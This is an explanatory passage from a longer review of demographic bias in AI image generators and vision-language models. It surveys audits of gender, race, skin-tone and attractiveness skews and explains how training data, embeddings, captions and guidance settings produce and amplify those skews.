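Wan and Chang found that the number of people in the picture can matter just as much. They asked DALL-E 3 for one person at a time, and then for two people with contrasting jobs, such as a CEO and an assistant. Their score adds a point for each person who fits the gender stereotype, subtracts a point for each who doesn't, and averages the results. It is easier to read as percentages:

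| DALL-E 3 | One person in the picture | Two people in the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men among people in stereotypically male occupations | 35% | 75% |
| Women among people in stereotypically female occupations | 75% | 73% |

DALL-E 3 drew mostly women in single portraits, even for stereotypically male occupations, but mostly men for the same occupations when it drew two people together. Anyone who tested only single portraits would have concluded that the male stereotype had disappeared or even reversed. The single-portrait test used only three pictures per occupation, but the difference between the two tests is large.

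The contrast was weaker for rank within one field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. Men were 36% of the people in powerful roles when drawn alone and 60% when drawn in pairs. One possible explanation for both results is that OpenAI had corrected single portraits in a way that didn't carry over to pairs. Another is that a prompt with two contrasting jobs leads the model to contrast the people in other ways too, including gender.

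### Language, income and skin tone

The language of the prompt also changes who appears. Klassert and colleagues wrote prompts in English and German and used software to label the generated faces as white, Black, Asian or Indian.

| Share of faces labelled white | English prompts | German prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 81% |
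| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground 2.5 | 91% | 88% |

Klassert and colleagues measured bias as the distance from an even spread across the groups. That is a demanding baseline for a German prompt, which may reasonably suggest a workplace in Germany. Still, 97% seems high for any large German employer, and an English speaker would get noticeably more varied people from the same model. The results for DALL-E 3 probably changed little because it rewrites prompts and, in doing so, translates German ones into English.

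German makes it harder to write a gender-neutral prompt, as Pew found when it translated job titles for its image searches. The standard word for an accountant, "Buchhalter", is grammatically masculine. Given titles like this, Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew men more than 80% of the time. That share may partly reflect a correct interpretation of the masculine word rather than bias.

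A prompt can also affect skin tone without mentioning ethnicity or country. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, used three commercial generators to make ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. Each prompt described the person as being from either a high-income or a low-income family. A language model then placed each face on the same ten-step skin-tone scale that Gleason and colleagues used for image search.

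When the family had a high income, 96.4% of the faces were in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% when it had a low income. The share dropped most for OpenAI's GPT-5 Image Mini, from 97.9% to 59.7%. It dropped from 100% to 83.7% for Google's Gemini and from 91.4% to 65.0% for xAI's Grok.

Every job title appeared with both incomes, so the titles can't explain the gap, even though local titles such as "boda boda driver" (a motorcycle taxi driver in East Africa) could lead the generators to draw darker faces. Asking for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup reduced the gap only slightly, and the reduction could be chance. These prompts aren't neutral in the usual sense, because they state a family's income. The study shows that the generators link income to skin tone. It can't show whether the link is stronger than it is among real people, because Maurya and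 colleagues had no real-world figures for comparison.

This result combines the same two patterns as the gender results. Most faces were light even for low-income families, which is a default, and the further change with income is a stereotype. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these patterns "ignorance" and "discrimination". To tell which is stronger, they compare pairs of prompts such as "a rich person" and "a poor person". Drawing too many white people for both counts as ignorance, while drawing too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" counts as discrimination.

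The resulting score runs from 0 for pure ignorance to 100 for pure discrimination. Eight mostly older open models scored between 62 and 66, so they showed both patterns, with discrimination somewhat stronger. Defaults could still be extreme on a single prompt. Luo and colleagues report that for "an attractive person", PixArt, an open generator, drew only young white people, 83% of them women.

The two patterns may need different remedies. Luo and colleagues suggest that more varied training data would help against ignorance, whereas discrimination would require breaking a learned link between a group and a concept. One prompt may not be enough to tell the patterns apart, because a model that draws white people for everything and a model that draws them only for wealthy people could give identical results for "a CEO".

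### Generated people are unusually attractive

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including recent ones such as GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Most prompts named an ethnicity or nationality, a sex and an occupation, such as a Nigerian female doctor, and no prompt mentioned looks. Prompts that name a group can't show which group a generator chooses by itself, but they can show what else it adds.

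In one study, 550 US adults rated 1,374 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. The average was higher for all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, ranging from 3.43 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 5.16 for GPT Image 1.5. Newer versions haven't clearly moved closer to the average for real people. GPT Image 2 scored slightly lower than its predecessor, at 4.91, but Midjourney rose from 4.07 in version 6 to 4.72 in version 8.

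The extra attractiveness wasn't equal across groups. Alvero and colleagues scored all the generated faces with three programs that estimate attractiveness. The highest-scoring group differed between programs, but all three gave their lowest scores to faces from prompts containing "Black", "Ethiopian" or "Nigerian".

Such programs may favour white faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. One program scored white people 0.23 points above Black people in the photographs, but 0.61 points above them in the generated pictures. The gap was also larger in the generated pictures for the other two programs. A constant preference for white faces can't explain that difference, although the software might still react differently to makeup or lighting on darker skin. The programs' scores matched human ratings only moderately, so the ranking of ethnic groups is less certain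 than the finding that generated people look better than real ones.

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether seeing such faces changes how people judge others. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone saw the same twelve profiles with photographs of real people. These were mixed with eight profiles that had photographs of real people, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group.

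Participants who had seen the AI faces would have invited 72.5% of those twelve applicants to an interview, compared with 77.4% for participants who had seen only ordinary photographs. The AI group also rated the applicants about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no detectable effect.

Most AI pictures would probably have a smaller effect than this. The eight AI faces the researchers picked had an average attractiveness of 5.75, higher than the average for any of the 23 rated generators, while the real faces averaged about 2.99. The two sets also differed in ethnicity and in how polished they looked, so the experiment can't confirm that attractiveness caused the change. The applicants who lost out were real people in general, rather than women or one ethnic group, so this harm is different from a demographic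 skew. A generator that drew every group in the right proportions could still cause it.

### What varies between generators, and what doesn't

*EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven recent image generators on emergency scenes, using prompts that gave no demographic details. It counted both the person in danger and the nearest bystander. Gender had the largest average skew and also varied most between models. The skew in skin tone was more similar across models and was substantial in all of them.

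Overall scores in that audit, where lower means less skew, ranged from about 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37 for Qwen-Image-2512, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's earlier model had drawn women 94% of the time for Balestri's prompts. The newer version may be more balanced, or prompts about emergencies may produce different people than "a human being" does. Finding out would require running both versions on the same prompts.

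Many image generators draw mostly white people by default, but fewer than half of DALL-E 3's faces were labelled white in either language. The older Stable Diffusion versions produced a share of white faces fairly close to that of the US workforce. The two newest commercial generators with published figures for the prompt "a person" had the highest shares of white faces, so newer models aren't necessarily more varied.

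Generators from different companies seem to share the strongest occupational stereotypes more often than they share defaults. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, CEOs were 100% male in SDXL's pictures and 98% male in those from Emu, Meta's generator, although Emu was more balanced overall. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), four generators all drew a politician as a man. Stereotypes also extend beyond occupations. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated pictures for 3,217 everyday prompts with five models and analysed about 2.3 million of them. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with other people, and men in scenes of technical or physical work.

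Researchers have begun to find the same associations in video. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), an early audit of OpenAI's Sora, reports that every secretary the model generated was a woman.

Between these extremes, the results depend much more on the generator and the prompt. One version of Stable Diffusion drew mostly male teachers, while the next drew slightly more women than men. Even "CEO" may not always produce a man, since DALL-E 3 drew mostly women for stereotypically male occupations when it drew one person at a time. It is still unknown whom the newest generators draw by default. Alvero and colleagues ran prompts that specified no sex or ethnicity on all 27 systems they tested, but they report only how attractive the people looked, not how many were women or how many were white.

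## How does a model come to link an occupation with a gender or race?

A model links an occupation with a gender or race mostly by learning which words and pictures appear together in its training data. That data depends on who does a job, but also on whom people photograph and write about, what they put in captions, and what developers collect. Developers' later training decisions change some of these links.

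### From the workplace to the caption

For many occupations, the skew starts in the workforce. Two thirds of US chief executives are men, so even a representative set of photographs would show mostly men. News photographs probably show a higher share of men, since they favour the heads of the largest companies. The effect of this selection is hard to measure because a search engine or a dataset's creators have usually selected among the pictures again before researchers see them.

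Writers are selective about which details they include. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) cites research showing that Wikipedia articles about women more often emphasise their gender, their husbands and their husbands' jobs. Writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more common than "male quarterback". A program that only counted neighbouring words would therefore rate nurses as more male than quarterbacks.

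Captions can also pair groups of people with unpleasant subjects. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million pictures with the text that accompanied them on the web. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find about 200 million people in these pictures and label their apparent gender and race. Among the people in pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, and Black people's share was 51% higher. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high, while white people's share was 22% lower.

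A caption with the word "murder" may describe a detective, an actor or a victim, not necessarily someone accused of the crime. But a model that learns from co-occurrence links the face with the word in every case.

### What developers collect and remove

Software classified about 42% of the people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women based on their appearance, and couldn't assign the rest to either group. Men were therefore about 55% of the people with a clear label, a smaller share than the output of many image generators might suggest. Girrbach and colleagues say this imbalance explains why CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, treats men as the default.

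That majority seems too small to be the whole explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose close predecessors learned from a larger LAION dataset, drew men in 77% of its pictures for a set of occupations that is evenly split between men and women overall. Pictures captioned with job titles may show men more often than the rest of the dataset does, or training may have increased the skew.

The racial imbalance is larger. More than half of the people in LAION-400M had no clear racial label, often because they were too small or obscured. The software labelled about 28% of all the people white, which is more than half of those with a label and roughly four times the figure for Black people, the next largest group. The labels are uncertain, though. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with each other about race only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

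Developers also decide where to look for pictures. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected 400 million captioned pictures to train CLIP. OpenAI's search terms included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, along with the titles of Wikipedia articles. People and subjects that English Wikipedia seldom covers are therefore likely to be rare in the dataset too. OpenAI hasn't released the dataset, so outside researchers often study LAION-400M, which was designed to be similar.

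Filters meant to remove offensive material can also remove text written by and about minorities. Wolfe and Caliskan cite a study that found this in C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, whose creators used a list of banned words to decide which pages to drop.

Smaller datasets made for research aren't necessarily more balanced. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined COCO and OpenImages, which researchers often use to train and test image recognition. Men made up 69% of the labelled people in COCO and 63% in OpenImages, both higher shares than in LAION-400M.

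### How words acquire a gender

An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often about 300. During training, a program processes a very large amount of text and adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar surroundings get similar lists. If "executive" often appears near "he", "his" and "chairman", its numbers move towards theirs. Words can also get similar lists without appearing next to each other, as long as they appear in the same kinds of sentences. That is why Bolukbasi and colleagues found "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", even though "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse".

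Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), measured such links with a simple score. It starts from cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score for a word *w* is its average similarity to one set of words, *A*, minus its average similarity to another set, *B*:

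s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

Here *a* stands for each word in *A* in turn, and *b* for each word in *B*. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, *A* contained only "he" and *B* contained only "she". Let "he" be (4, 3), "she" be (3, 4) and "executive" be (1, 0). To find the cosine of "executive" and "he", we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, giving 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4. We then divide by the product of the two embeddings' vector lengths, 1 × 5, to get 0.8.

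| Word | Invented embedding | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| executive | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| nurse | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

"Executive" is fairly similar to both pronouns, as expected of a word for a person. Only the difference between the two similarities shows a link with gender. The real test used eight words in each set, such as "he", "man" and "brother", to reduce the effect of any one word's unusual uses.

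The 2016 preprint of the study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan), compared a scaled version of these scores with US employment statistics for 50 occupations, including manager, plumber and librarian. The more women worked in an occupation, the more strongly its word was associated with women, with a correlation of 0.90 out of a possible 1. The program built the embeddings from 840 billion words of web text, without any employment figures.

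So the text contained a fairly accurate ranking of occupations by gender. It may still have exaggerated the differences between them. The scores aren't percentages, and the correlation would still be 0.90 if every score doubled or moved the same distance towards "he".

The researchers also compared men's and women's first names. Men's names were closer than women's to eight career words, including "executive", and women's names were closer to words about family. The difference was 1.81 on a scale with a maximum of 2. A test of race also used names, but it measured their closeness to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace" rather than to occupations. Names common among white Americans were closer to the pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were.

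Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he" in word embeddings trained on Google News. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the male end. Financier and boss were also among the twelve most male occupations. The ranking closely matched one from embeddings trained on different text (a correlation of 0.81), so it wasn't specific to news writing.

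The paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues is better known for its analogies. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives a direction, and if adding it to "king" leads to "queen", the embeddings have captured a relationship between the words. Adding it to "computer programmer" led to "homemaker". The researchers used a program to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and asked ten US workers whether each one reflected a gender stereotype. At least five said yes for 29 of the analogies, including "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon".

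The "homemaker" example is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that the usual software never returns a word that is already in the question, so it couldn't have answered "computer programmer". When they removed that rule, it did, and it completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor" instead of "gynecologist".

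But without the rule, the analogy test mostly returns the word it started with. Even "man is to king as woman is to" gives "king", so the new answers don't show that the embeddings are free of bias either. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and recommend other ways of measuring them. The association score is one such measure, because it compares distances directly and doesn't force the software to pick a different word.

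### How CLIP connects words with pictures

CLIP applies the same idea to pictures. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a caption. The training program takes a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts the model so that each picture's embedding is closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. If the captions that mention a CEO mostly belong to pictures of men in suits, the embedding for "CEO" will move towards whatever those pictures have in common.

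A search engine built on CLIP can then turn a query into an embedding and return the pictures closest to it, even if their captions don't contain the query's words. Image generators can use the embeddings too. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) notes that Stable Diffusion 2.1 does. A generator must also learn to draw by training on captioned pictures, so it can acquire an association from those pictures as well as from the embeddings.

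OpenAI's original paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), already contained an example similar to the CEO case. The researchers had CLIP choose labels for pictures of men and women. When they counted only labels that CLIP gave a probability of at least 4%, "executive" appeared for men but not for women, and when they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, it appeared for both. CLIP did link "executive" with women, but more weakly, so the choice of threshold determined whether a user would see the link.

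Wolfe and Caliskan tested which people CLIP labels simply as "a person". They used tens of thousands of face photographs, balanced across the groups they were comparing. For each face, they checked whether CLIP rated "a photo of a person" as a better match than any label that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". They then repeated the test with gender and age labels.

| People in the photographs | "Person" beat every label for | How often |
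| --- | --- | --- |
| White | Race | 47.9% |
| Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian or Southeast Asian | Race | 5.0% or less |
| Men | Gender | 26.7% |
| Women | Gender | 15.2% |
| Men aged 50–59 | Age | 47.4% |
| Women aged 50–59 | Age | 25.3% |

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used three other sets of faces to compare how well CLIP matched the labels "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" to each face. CLIP scored the label without a race as the better match for 33% to 54% of the white faces, depending on the set.

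These results may reflect how people write captions. People rarely write "white" when they describe a white person, and the same habit of leaving out what is expected makes "male nurse" more common than "female nurse". "A photo of a white person" may therefore match almost any picture poorly, so that "a photo of a person" scores higher even when the person is white. The results show whose race CLIP tends to leave out, but they don't necessarily show that CLIP associates "person" with white people, or directly show which faces it would rank highest in a search for "a person".

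The 2023 study of Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes closer to answering that, because it started from the prompt. The model's pictures of "a person" most resembled its pictures of light-skinned men from Western countries. But the researchers measured the resemblance with CLIP embeddings, so any bias in CLIP could have affected both the pictures and the measurement. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that language-and-image models also link being American with being white, and that the link carries over into applications that use the models.

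### Gender is in the whole picture

Developers can try to break these links by hiding the people in training pictures or deleting words such as "he" and "she" from training text, but deleting the words leaves many indirect links in place. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". They attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender, although neither word refers to women.

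Meister and colleagues tested the same idea on pictures. They trained a classifier to tell pictures of women from pictures of men, then removed more and more of each picture. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random picture of a woman as more female than a random picture of a man. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier received (COCO pictures) | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
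| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's outline, with no background | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The average colour of a photo, expressed as three numbers, was enough to predict better than chance whether it showed a man or a woman. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were photographed close up. Women took up 18% of the picture on average, and men 13%. Skateboards and ties were among the objects that best predicted a man, and handbags and hair driers were among those that best predicted a woman.

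Links between occupation and gender are hard to remove partly because they can be indirect. If an image generator has learned that CEOs wear suits and ties, and that people in ties are usually men, it could draw a man for "CEO" without any direct link between the two. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found similar links in CLIP's embeddings. In a gender classifier that used these embeddings, strengthening the feature for a beard made the answer "male" more likely, and strengthening the one for glasses made it slightly more likely. Strengthening the feature for blonde hair made "female" more likely.

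Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that tries to remove gender from pictures automatically. About 77% of the pixels it removed were in the background, and on average it removed a fifth of the background. A model trained on such pictures would lack much of the information it needs to recognise objects. These experiments show which clues are available, but not which ones a particular model uses. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained for another task might ignore many of them.

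### How much of a model's skew can the data explain?

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to compare LAION-400M with models trained on it or on similar data. They took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they counted how many of the pictures with that word in the caption showed women, leaving out any that showed both men and women. Then they used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each kind of person, and counted the women.

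Words that appeared with more women in the dataset generally produced more women in the generated pictures. The share of women in the dataset predicted about 64% of the variation between words in the pictures. For CLIP, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on which photographs the researchers used to represent men and women. Comparing a model's output with its dataset gives much more direct evidence than comparing it with employment statistics, which leaves out how workplaces come to be represented in the dataset.

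Some of the remaining 36% of the variation is probably noise, since each result came from about 100 pictures. Some could also come from the data in less direct ways, as with "softball" and "receptionist". The figures therefore don't show that 64% of the bias comes from the data and 36% from the model.

The 64% figure also describes only differences between words. If the share of women in a generator's images were 20 percentage points lower than in the dataset for every word, the data would still predict its results perfectly by this measure, despite the generator's strong male default. The figure is therefore good evidence about where stereotypes come from, but little evidence about the defaults that audits of image generators have found.

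Girrbach and colleagues couldn't draw a conclusion about race, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. They also didn't retrain any models on altered data, which would have been a stronger test of cause and effect. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) had earlier proposed a way to trace bias in word embeddings to its sources in the training text.

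### Does a model only reflect its data?

A model's bias comes partly from its data, but the data is itself the result of decisions, such as how to caption the images. Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a new description of each person in LAION-400M, and these descriptions contained few words related to crime. Training on the same pictures with the new descriptions would probably produce a weaker link between Black faces and crime, although the researchers didn't train a model to test this.

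The labels that a developer gives a finished model to choose from also affect its results. For *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), researchers gave CLIP a list of labels for faces that included "criminal", "thief" and several non-human labels, including animals. CLIP assigned a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of pictures of people aged 10 to 19. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 14.7%, although neither the model nor its training data had changed.

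After a language model has learned from its main collection of text, developers usually train it further on example answers and feedback on its replies. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows this process in OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. The researchers gave each version an invented person's occupation and education and asked for a story. When they didn't specify a gender, the version from every later stage of training was more likely than the original to choose a woman. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which the researchers consider too small a difference to explain the change.

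Further training can also change a model's answers without removing the underlying association. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. The more than 800 generated pictures showed people at work with their faces hidden. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never included a gender in their answers. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

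The researchers then compared the models' internal numbers for each picture with the embeddings of male and female words, much as Caliskan and colleagues had done with text. In the middle layers of the network, the numbers for hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers were closer to the female words. This difference mostly disappeared by the last layers, and the models answered "male". When the numbers were closer to the male words, they stayed that way through the last layers. One model showed a milder form of this pattern before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so that training seems to have strengthened the pattern but not created it.

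Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a majority of men in the training data can't easily explain this, because the models guessed "male" even for occupations in which the data probably shows many women. But their pictures may have contained subtle clues to gender. A person checked each one for visible signs, yet Meister and colleagues' classifier could often tell men from women by outline alone. If the generator drew male-shaped figures under the aprons and uniforms, some of the guesses were reasonable. Marin-Llobet and colleagues got similar results with real photographs, but they tested only construction workers and nurses.

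The skew doesn't arise in the same place in every model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trace the loss of the female lean to the way the models process pictures, because the models kept the lean when given only the name of the occupation. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a different test, replacing some of a model's internal numbers and measuring how the answer changed. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model, the effect of gender grew steadily through the layers that process language and stayed flat in those that process the picture. In a later model from the same family, the picture layers had a larger role.

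Researchers have found similar structures in image generators. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies internal features that affect the gender, age and race of the people a generator draws. For *FairFlow* (2026), researchers wrote pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but different genders or races. They copied the internal numbers from one prompt's run into the other's, one layer at a time, and checked how closely the resulting picture matched the first prompt's picture. In both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, a few layers accounted for most of the effect. Because the prompts stated the gender or race, the experiment shows where a generator carries that information, but not why the word "CEO" alone is enough to produce a man.

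## Why can a model's output be more skewed than its training data?

A model can exaggerate the skew in its training data because guessing the majority group often gives the best score, and because the usual settings of image generators favour typical results. The skew may grow further if the model's output is used in later training data. But some of the measured amplification comes from comparing short prompts with training captions that describe the people in the pictures in more detail.

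### More skewed than what?

Strictly, amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data, but many studies use the word for output that is more skewed than the workforce. Either can occur without the other. Suppose 33% of chief executives are women, but women make up only 20% of the chief executives in an image generator's training pictures. If 20% of the chief executives it draws are women, its output is 13 percentage points below the workforce figure but no more skewed than its training data. If the training pictures had instead shown 45% women and the generator drew 33%, its output would match the workforce but still be more skewed than its training data.

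*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* concludes that image generators amplify the imbalances in labour data, meaning that their output is more skewed than the workforce. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, point to the same looser use of "amplify" in the early audit by Bianchi and colleagues, which compared Stable Diffusion's output with real-world statistics. A developer can't tell from such a comparison whether to change the training pictures or the way the model learns and draws.

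### Guessing the majority

The best-known evidence of amplification in the strict sense comes from software that labels pictures. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model on imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but the model identified only 16% of the cooks as men in new pictures, which the researchers assumed had a similar mix of people.

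A simple calculation shows why a model might do this. Suppose it can't see whether a cook is a man or a woman, but has learned that 67% of cooks are women. If it always answers "woman", it will be right 67% of the time. If it answers "woman" 67% of the time and "man" 33%, it will be right only 56% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33). Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours always answering "woman", so a 67% majority in the data becomes 100% in the output.

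Most pictures do contain clues, so the effect is usually smaller. If the model could recognise the cook's gender in half the pictures and answered "woman" for the rest, it would label about 84% of the cooks as women, the share Zhao and colleagues found. They didn't measure how many pictures lacked clues, so this is only an illustration.

On average across all the activities studied, the majority gender's share was 5.0 percentage points higher in the model's labels than in the training pictures. In a second test, on objects that appear with people in the COCO collection, the average increase was 3.6 points. Some changes were much larger. For example, men were 40% of the people "serving" in the training pictures but 12% in the model's labels. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, compared with about two thirds of the objects.

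Amplification was stronger where the training pictures were already lopsided. When one gender's share was above 70%, it rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points for activities and 8.1 for objects. This is a little surprising, because a small majority has more room to grow. Perhaps a large majority also leads the model to override weak clues, so that it mislabels some people whose gender is fairly easy to see.

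The extra skew contributed little to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues added a rule that kept the model's gender proportions close to those in the training data. The rule removed 40.5% of the extra skew for activities and 47.5% for objects, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01% on activities and from 45.40% to 45.38% on objects.

A language model that always chose the most probable next word would have the same problem. If "she" had a 67% chance of being the next word in a sentence about a cook, the model would write "she" every time. Chatbots usually choose partly at random, so they sometimes write the less likely word.

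### Following the prompt more closely

Most image generators also have a random element. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, and different noise leads to a different person. A generator trained on pictures with 70% men could in principle draw men 70% of the time.

Image generators use a setting called guidance. At each step, the model makes one prediction based on the prompt and another without it. The program then pushes the picture in the direction that leads from the second prediction to the first. A number, *w*, sets how hard it pushes. At *w* = 1, the program uses the prediction based on the prompt. Higher values give pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

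Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, start from a formula for the mix of pictures that guidance aims to produce. If we assume that all pictures of a given group fit the prompt equally well, it simplifies to this:

share of group g ∝ p(g given prompt)^w × p(g)^(1 − w)

Here p(g given prompt) is the group's share at *w* = 1, and p(g) is its share without a prompt. Suppose the prompt gives 70% men and 30% women, while pictures without a prompt are evenly split. At *w* = 2, the value for men is 0.7² × 0.5⁻¹ = 0.98, and for women it is 0.3² × 0.5⁻¹ = 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 1.16, gives about 84% men and 16% women. At *w* = 4, men's share would be 97%.

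Real generators follow this formula only roughly. At *w* = 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the formula would turn a 70% share of men into 99.8%, and nearly every occupation would come out all male or all female. Gupta and Brown used that setting for all four versions they tested, yet some occupations, such as hair stylists, still came out fairly mixed. This is partly because pictures of the same group don't all fit a prompt equally well, and partly because the step-by-step process only approximates the intended mix.

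Guidance still has a clear effect. Kim and colleagues generated pictures of 33 occupations with FLUX.2, a recent open generator, at five guidance settings from *w* = 1 to *w* = 5. For the average occupation, women's share of the pictures differed by 15.9 percentage points between the settings with the most and fewest women. When the researchers changed only the guidance step to counteract this, the difference fell to 8.4 points.

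However, guidance wasn't the main source of the skew. At the worst setting for each occupation, women's share was on average 44.3 percentage points from an equal split, and after the change it was still 36.0 points away.

The formula may also help explain why generators exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. Increasing guidance leaves a group's share unchanged only if that share is the same with and without the prompt. If pictures generated without a prompt show more women than men, guidance will push even an evenly split occupation towards men. For example, if 60% of those pictures show women, an occupation with 50% women would drop to 40% at *w* = 2.

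Kim and colleagues found a pattern like this in two generators. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance reduced women's share in occupations where it was below about 63% and raised it where it was higher. In Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point was about 61%. Guidance increased the majority's share in 96% of FLUX.2's tests of mostly male occupations, but in only 40% of those of mostly female ones. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%. When the researchers shifted the models' unprompted predictions towards men, the turning points moved to about 50% and 52%, and the asymmetry shrank.

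This could explain why, in earlier audits, SDXL drew mostly women for "a person" but mostly men for occupations. If SDXL tends to draw women when the prompt says little, guidance could increase the share of men when the prompt names a job. This is only a possibility, because Kim and colleagues didn't test SDXL and "a person" isn't the same as no prompt.

Other settings can also determine whether the same trained model reduces or amplifies the skew in its training data. Roos and colleagues trained a generator on face photographs in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Its pictures followed this pattern less often than the training data did when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong.

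For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Roos and colleagues varied only the number of steps, using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and generally rose with the number of steps. They suspect that the calculation is rougher with few steps, which makes some pictures deviate from their most likely path. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a developer might be able to reduce the skew by using fewer steps, with little loss of quality. Because the share of men depends on the settings, it is hard to give a single figure for what a model has learned.

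### How captions can create the appearance of amplification

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection that supplied its training pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions named it and generated 500 pictures with each of four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then used software to label everyone's apparent gender.

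They measured amplification as the change in distance from an equal split:

amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

If women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, the distance from an even split would grow from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, which looks strong.

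But almost 60% of the training captions included a word for gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

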